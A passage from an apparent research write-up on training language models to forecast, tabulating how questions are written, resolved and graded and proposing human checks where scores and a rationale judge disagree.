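| Writing questions | Models write drafts; people revise the criteria and check a sample | Automatic writing tested; the effect of human revision on training is not |
| Resolving questions | A separate model that can't see the forecasts; people check a random sample | Tested, with errors on a few percent of questions |
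| Grading the probability | A proper scoring rule, with no bonus that depends on the number | Tested |
| Grading the reasoning | Automatic checks for gibberish and missing explanations | Tested only along with other changes |
| Grading the reasoning | A judge tested on resolved questions, which screens out the weakest rationales | Proposal |

People could first check the questions where the score and the judge disagree. A good score for a forecast with a poor rationale may mean that the answer leaked or that the model was lucky, as in the Iran example, where the model's evidence was two years old. If several well-argued forecasts get terrible scores on the same question, the resolver may have made a mistake. People should also check some questions at random, because errors that affect both the score and the judge would not produce a disagreement.
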